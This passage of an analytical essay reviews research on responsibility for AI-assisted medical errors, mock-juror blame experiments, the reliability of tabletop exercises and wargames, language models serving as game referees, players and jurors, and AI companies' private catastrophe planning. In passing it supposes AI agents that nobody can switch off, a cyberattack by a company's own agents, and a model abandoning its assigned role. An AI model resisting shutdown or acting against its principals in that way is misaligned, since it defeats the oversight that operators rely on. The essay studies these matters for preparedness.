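Holding doctors fully responsible may not make them more accurate. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 doctors ten written cases and advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who were told they bore full responsibility diagnosed 59.6 percent of cases correctly, almost the same as the 59.2 percent in a control group. Doctors who were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI got 71.7 percent right. This is an early result, with only 24 doctors in each group, but it suggests that a reminder at the moment of disagreement could improve accuracy more than the threat of a later lawsuit.

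### What the mock jurors could not do

Participants in the second radiology experiment received a short legal instruction that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that other radiologists would ordinarily use in the circumstances. But they received no evidence of what other radiologists would have done. At a real trial, each side would call an expert on that point, and testimony that most radiologists would have missed this bleed might matter more than the workflow.

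The mock jurors decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A patient who wins on that point must still prove that the mistake caused the damage, and a brain bleed can do harm even without t-PA.

The participants also did not deliberate, since each answered an online questionnaire. Deliberation could make the effect of workflow larger. If a court drew juries of twelve at random from people like those in the second experiment, about 94 percent of juries judging the single reading would begin with a majority for the patient, compared with 47 percent of those judging the double reading. If juries usually sided with their initial majority, the gap between the two workflows would grow from 22 percentage points to 47. But discussion could also shrink the gap, for example if one juror pointed out that the double reader had ignored an alarm after a second look.

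The most important limitation for questions of accountability is that the radiologist was the only defendant. But the hospital decides whether doctors see the AI's result first, whether they have time for two readings and what the software records, and the developer decides how easily the AI raises an alarm. A participant who mainly blamed the hospital for rushing its staff had to find against either the radiologist or the patient. So the 75 percent rate of findings against the single reader isn't evidence that people want radiologists, rather than hospitals or developers, to answer for such errors. Radiologists themselves disagree. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's harmful result, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

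A hospital on trial might also benefit from double reading. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants blamed institutions more after harm involving AI, unless the institutions' clinicians had visibly engaged with the AI's output.

One experiment did let people divide the blame, although none of its cases involved a hospital. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans two cases each of accidental harm. Participants first split the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

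Thirty-six percent of participants had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case. When they could no longer do so, they moved part of its share to the victim or the user instead of the company in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Some of this shift was inevitable, because the other parties' percentages have to rise when one party is removed, but 26 answers still showed a shift after the researchers adjusted for that.

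Three participants show how much this can matter. All three began with the same division of fault in a case about an author's manuscript that leaked after an editor put it into an AI system. The last column assumes a loss of $100,000 and a common American rule that reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the fault.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
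| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues next taught the participants a compensation rule and showed them how their percentages would translate into money. Some rules had a threshold at which a victim's compensation or a defendant's liability jumped. Knowing who would pay had little effect on how people assigned fault. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold after people learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned rules without one.

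In a hospital, the radiologist is the AI's user and might therefore take some of the blame for a faulty AI. The 2025 experiment found no evidence of this: participants were no more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had missed the disease too. But they could answer only yes or no. Repeating the brain bleed case and letting people divide the fault between the radiologist, the hospital and the developer could show whether they blame the doctor for a single reading under time pressure or the hospital that required it.

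## How far the findings of exercises can be trusted

The mock juror experiments show how often chance alone would produce a difference between groups. Most tabletop exercises and wargames have no such figure, because organisers run them a few times at most, change several things between runs and have no comparison group that went without the exercise. Readers of an after-action report therefore have to judge whether the gaps it lists are real, and whether finding them will improve the response to a real emergency.

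### Feeling prepared and being prepared

Much of the research on whether exercises work comes from health emergencies. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is The Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies, 65 of them American. Participants typically felt better prepared afterwards and better understood their own and their partners' roles, and organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at effects on people's later work or on a real emergency. The reviewers could not tell whether the improvements last or lead to a better response.

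*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* gives a typical example of this evidence. In a survey from a tabletop exercise, more than 85 percent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed with the statement "I think we are better prepared for a future health emergency". People who have spent a day working through a crisis with colleagues may well think so even if no plan has changed. Lower agreement can also reflect greater learning. Someone who left Exercise Cygnus alarmed about care homes had learned more than someone who left reassured, but would have agreed less with this statement.

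The evidence had improved little by 2025. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) looked for research on how to design better exercises and found 15 usable studies. Ten of them evaluated a single exercise, and many relied on the reflections of the people who had designed it. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the review's quality criteria. One study surveyed its participants again after one month and six months, but these surveys still mostly measured what people said about themselves. Chambers and colleagues call the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research".

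Some evidence suggests that exercises help. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, cites research linking regular participation to a better overall response. Countries that had exercised together also reported that it helped them in the 2009 flu pandemic. But a country with the staff and money to hold regular exercises would probably respond better anyway. The same paper found that participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, the function that matters most here.

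A more direct test is to compare an exercise's findings with what later goes wrong. ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service for emergency planners, lists a 2012 study that searched after-action reports on real incidents for common problems, partly to help planners design exercises. Planners could also check whether their exercises reveal the same problems. Some of the exercises on AI and pandemics do well when compared with later events. Cygnus revealed the shortage of care capacity before Covid, and RAND's players asked for a way to trace AI agents to their owner about a year before Hugging Face needed one. Such examples make exercises look more reliable than they are, though, because people remember the warnings that came true.

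Organisers could also measure performance instead of asking about it, but they would need a drill as well as a tabletop. Suppose the British bank in the invented case has 20 regional teams. It could run a tabletop for ten of them, chosen at random, wait six months, and then give all 20 the same unannounced drill. If the ten trained teams took 40 minutes on average to find someone who could switch off the agent, and the others took two hours, the tabletop probably caused the difference. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, a study of the response to a terrorist attack, cites advice to hold tabletops before more complicated exercises of this kind.

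### The scenario, the stakes and the players

Players can find only the gaps that the scenario leads them to. Cygnus, for example, started too late in its outbreak to expose Britain's lack of a good way to stop a virus early. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) quotes Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, as warning that methods which assume we already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights". It also reports that the group counted a game as invalid if it looked sound but misled the people who acted on it.

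No scenario can cover everything. A narrow one may answer its own question well, but readers are misled if they assume that an issue missing from the report isn't a problem. RAND's report on Robot Insurgency contains nothing about compensation, but that doesn't mean the players thought the victims would be paid. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting someone else add to the scenario. In the bank's exercise, an outside lawyer could write two injects that the planners see only on the day, perhaps taken from a dispute the lawyer has handled.

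The lack of real stakes is harder to fix, and it makes it easy for players to promise things they might not do in reality. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games give players a strong bias towards action that "runs contrary to reality". A real minister might wait three days for legal advice, but a player with half an hour left will usually act.

A common reply to complaints about realism is that an exercise can be useful without being realistic. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, reviewed research on simpler simulations for health workers and found many of the same learning benefits as in full-scale drills, including practice in teamwork and the discovery of gaps in plans, at much lower cost. This is a good answer, but a full-scale drill doesn't put anyone's job or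 money at risk either, so the comparison provides little evidence about how people behave when they have something to lose.

The lack of real stakes matters more for some questions than for others. An exercise without stakes can settle whether a contract gives the bank access to the developer's logs, because the answer doesn't depend on how players feel. Whether the developer would obey the contract depends almost entirely on incentives, so a player's promise to cooperate is weak evidence. A refusal is stronger evidence if the player had nothing to gain by refusing. The players' reasons are often more useful than their decisions, and Downes-Martin considered it a basic error to treat the decisions as a game's main product. For example, if the developer's player says that the company's insurers would forbid any disclosure, someone can check with the insurers afterward.

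The players are also whoever was willing and available. In one Robot Insurgency session, for example, most were junior analysts. League and Dawson note that players' backgrounds produce biases that are difficult to assess or control for. An unrepresentative group seriously weakens any claim about how people generally behave, such as that governments act too late.

Having unusually experienced players is less of a problem when an exercise is used to show that a gap exists. If experienced officials cannot say who would declare a national crisis, less experienced ones are unlikely to know. The finding could still be wrong, because someone who wasn't at the exercise may have the answer. The players might conclude that nobody can switch off a bank's AI agent at a weekend, even though a night-shift engineer at the supplier does it every month. It would be sensible to show the draft findings to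 the people who were absent before publishing them.

### What a referee can change

Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise that cost about $250 million, is the best-known case of referees changing the course of a game. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy forces. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so the Americans couldn't intercept them, then used missiles and small boats to sink 16 American warships, including an aircraft carrier. The referees restored the ships and later restricted what his forces could do. Van Riper gave up his command and complained that the exercise had become scripted.

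General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision to bring the ships back. He argued that a force killed on the first day can either sit idle for the rest of the exercise or return so that everyone learns more. Pace had a point, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise. But after the ships returned, the exercise could only show how well American units worked together, and was no longer a fair test of whether they would have beaten Van Riper.

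Downes-Martin concluded that the referee is the dominant player in a game, because deciding the results of moves means deciding what is real for everyone else. Game designers have been trying to limit this power for two centuries. Prussian wargames in the 1820s settled battles with tables and dice, a method current handbooks call rigid adjudication. By the 1870s, many umpires had switched to their own judgement, which the handbooks call free adjudication, because the rules were too slow. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the referee may change.

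Epstein tested how much the choice matters with a game about OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The game has seven roles, including the lab, the investigators, a regulator and rival labs, and it explores what the investigators could prove about the agents' intentions. Each player states the odds that an action will succeed, and the referee turns these odds into a target for a roll of a 20-sided die. A roll of 12, for example, succeeds against a target of 11 but fails against 13. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed across nine games with 378 actions, so that only a different ruling could change an outcome.

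The referees were language models, and each judged the same actions twice. The second time, 3 to 6 percent of outcomes changed when the referees could adjust a target from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent (53 to 60 of the 378 actions) changed when they set the target themselves. Replacing one model with another added about three percentage points to this, though nine games are too few to confirm the difference.

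A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes but changed the total number of successes by only eight, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. Someone who compared only the overall success rates would have thought the panel and the rulebook nearly agreed. But a game's conclusions often depend on a few particular moves. This game's published findings include that the lab let outside investigators examine part of the incident, and that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents. One of the four findings depends on only 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time a judge ruled again.

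Epstein measured whether rulings were consistent, not whether they were right, and a rulebook can give the same wrong answer every time. The players followed a script, so they did not react to rulings as people would in a live game. Human referees may also be more or less consistent than these models. Epstein belongs to the Long Game Project, which built the game and published its findings, although the results are hardly favourable to it.

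The practical advice takes little effort to follow. Referees can write down the reason for each ruling, and several of them can rule independently and use the median. Organisers can state how many rulings each conclusion depends on. Some designers also record how much the referees' estimates differ, as a sign of doubt, but in Epstein's test these differences did not show which rulings were fragile.

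### How many runs it takes

A single exercise can easily miss a gap. Suppose nobody at the bank can switch off the agent at a weekend, and each run has a 30 percent chance of exposing this. If runs are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, for four runs and 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, for ten.

| Probability that one run exposes the gap | Missed by one run | Missed by four runs | Missed by ten runs |
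|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 66% | 35% |

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times and Viral Uplift ten times. On these figures, ten runs would be enough to reveal fairly visible gaps but would often miss rare ones.

The figures are too optimistic, because runs of one exercise are not independent. Smith and colleagues used the same scenario for all four runs of Robot Insurgency, so anything it left out was missing from all four. Suppose there is an even chance that a scenario can expose the gap, and that if it can, each run does so with probability 0.6. A single run would still have a 0.3 chance of exposing the gap, but ten runs of one scenario would miss it about half the time, and so would a hundred. Organisers would gain much more from spreading the ten runs across different scenarios than from adding runs of the same one.

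| How the organisers use ten runs | Probability of missing the gap |
|---|---|
| One scenario, ten times | 50% |
| Two scenarios, five times each | 26% |
| Five scenarios, twice each | 7% |
| Ten scenarios, once each | 3% |

This assumes that the scenarios differ enough for one to succeed where another fails, which is unlikely if the same person writes all ten. Analysts create a similar problem. If the notetakers' form has no space for who would pay, the records of all ten runs will omit it. A facilitator who has heard a concern in the first three runs may also steer the fourth group towards it, and the report will then list it as a concern raised in every run.

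Repeating an exercise can also add false findings, which after-action reports don't account for. Players sometimes report a gap that doesn't exist, for example because nobody in the room has read the contract that covers it. Suppose 20 such false alarms are possible, each with a probability of 0.1 in any one run. If the organisers list everything that anyone raised, the report would contain an average of two false alarms after one run and about 13 after ten.

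If organisers keep only the gaps that come up in at least three of the ten runs, the expected number of false alarms falls from 13 to between one and two. But a real gap with a 0.3 probability of coming up in each run then has only a 62 percent chance of being reported, compared with 97 percent if a single mention is enough. RAND faces the same trade-off when it compares notes across runs to find what recurs. For a gap that someone can look up, such as a missing clause, checking the contract is better than counting mentions.

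False alarms mostly go uncounted because nobody has a reason to look for them. An agency that spends money on closing a gap rarely checks afterwards whether the gap existed. Evaluations therefore include warnings that came true and disasters that nobody foresaw, but omit unnecessary precautions, even though the money spent on them could have closed a real gap.

### Language models as players and jurors

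Language models could make it much easier to repeat a game. They can play the same crisis hundreds of times overnight, while senior officials may not have time to play it twice. League and Dawson argue that separating the effects of players, referees and rules would take experiments too large for even a well-funded game with human players.

Their own trial illustrates the problem. They had AI systems play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the states tested nuclear weapons as a warning but avoided war. They avoided war again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. In earlier simulations by Kenneth Payne, 95 percent of games included tactical nuclear use.

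League and Dawson suspect that the objective, rather than a general tendency in the models, caused the escalation. They acknowledge that they can't be sure, because they ran each version only a few times and their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's offered a menu. The same doubt would arise in a game about an AI failure, where a player told to protect the developer may withhold the logs only because of that instruction. Organisers would have to accept this uncertainty with human players, but with models they could run the game 200 times with the instruction and 200 times without it.

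More runs of one model may not add much, however, because they all share its blind spots, much as ten runs can share a scenario. Models may also be poor substitutes for people in the very ways that create accountability gaps. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions would not capture how weird people are. In Cygnus, officials ignored the pandemic plans and relied on their memories of swine flu. A model given the plans would probably have read them, and nobody would have learned that officials ignore them.

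Organisers also use models as referees. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes a few seminars that used them to speed up adjudication, after games with strict rules had left too little time for learning. This use is fairly safe, because students discuss the result and nobody makes policy from it. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) were fairly hopeful in *Shall We Play a Game?* about language models in open-ended wargames, where players can attempt anything.

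A year later, Matlin (2026) took a much stricter view in the position paper *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*. When models fill both roles, their language determines both what the players attempt and what happens as a result. Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument for relying on the game that outsiders can check. Matlin names five ways such games fail, and the second column applies each to a game about the bank's agent.

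| Failure | What it might look like in the bank's case |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Managers who have already decided to blame the supplier cite the game as the reason |
| Adjudication opacity | The referee rules that the bank cannot get the logs, and nobody can establish why |
| Role collapse | The model playing the developer starts helping the bank, against the developer's interests |
| Escalation through adjudication | The referee turns a late email into a run on the bank, although no player did anything drastic |
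| Failure of strategic imagination | No player thinks of simply waiting until the logs reach their deletion date |

For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to test the AI systems themselves, before they influence real decisions. This restriction seems right for a government that might retaliate against another country because of a simulated result. It is probably too strict for a bank whose staff check each possible gap the models suggest against its contracts, because a bad suggestion would waste only an afternoon.

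Models have also served as jurors. On 24 October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. The fictional defendant was a Black 17-year-old accused of helping to rob a white student by standing behind him while somebody else demanded money. Law students gave unscripted testimony and arguments, which the models received as text. At first, ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit, because the defendant's presence did not prove that he had shared the robber's intent.

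Joseph Kennedy, the professor who designed the trial and presided over it, based the case on a similar one he had defended in juvenile court. The judge in that case "convicted quickly", and an appeal court upheld the decision. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), the contrast with the AI jury's acquittal raised the question of whether the models had exposed human bias or missed something that people would have seen.

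This single trial can't show which verdict was more accurate, because nobody knows whether the real defendant was guilty. The students' evidence also differed from the evidence in the real case, which a judge decided without a jury. Kennedy said that people would return a guilty verdict in such a case "a number of times", but no human jury heard the students' version.

Panelists identified more specific problems in a discussion after the trial. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher, noticed that the models had given confidence scores of about 0.55 while describing themselves as undecided. If such a score is the probability of guilt, it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the vote should have been not guilty. Eisha Jain, a law professor, said that real jurors draw on their own lives, such as how they made decisions at 15. They can also acquit someone they believe is guilty if they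 think the case doesn't belong in a criminal court, and Jain doubted that the models would consider this. Kennedy also opposes using AI as jurors in criminal cases.

Such juries could still help researchers prepare an experiment. A researcher could give models 500 versions of the missed brain bleed case, changing one fact at a time, to see which facts alter the verdict, and then test the two or three most promising facts on human mock jurors. Only the test on human jurors would produce evidence about people, but using models to choose the facts could save a good deal of money.

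### Who sees the results of private exercises

AI companies run exercises of their own. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected it within six to 12 months.

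These exercises cover public and political anger as well as the damage. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down. According to Curi, the work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of potential scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and that "these scenarios are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

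OpenAI's reply is reasonable up to a point, since a company that did no such planning would be negligent. The companies also have good reasons to hold exercises in private. An engineer is more likely to admit that nobody can halt a runaway agent on a Sunday if no regulator, competitor or journalist will read the notes, and publishing a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers.

Companies also have a less respectable reason to limit what they record. Negligence depends on what a defendant could have foreseen, so a company that had rehearsed a cyberattack by its own AI agents would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. Notes from a careful exercise could be more damaging in court than no notes, particularly if the company found a weakness and didn't fix it. Lawyers may advise staff to keep the record short, and the company then loses much of what it could have learned.

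Secrecy also keeps others from learning from an exercise. If a developer discovers that its logs would not identify a stolen account, its rivals may have the same problem and its customers may want a better contract, but none of them will hear about it. British care homes were in a similar position after Cygnus. Exercises on political reaction raise a further problem, because a company that briefs Congress can choose which of its findings to mention, and lawmakers who haven't seen the rest may write a law that doesn't address the company's weaknesses.

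Companies could remove some of this conflict by withholding who said what and any detail that would help an attacker, while publishing each gap, the person responsible for closing it and the deadline. Hallett's similar publication rule covers British governments but not companies. If publishing even a short list would be dangerous, a regulator with the power to act on it could inspect it in confidence. An outsider would also need to attend the exercise, because a company that writes the list alone can leave out the gaps it doesn't intend to close.
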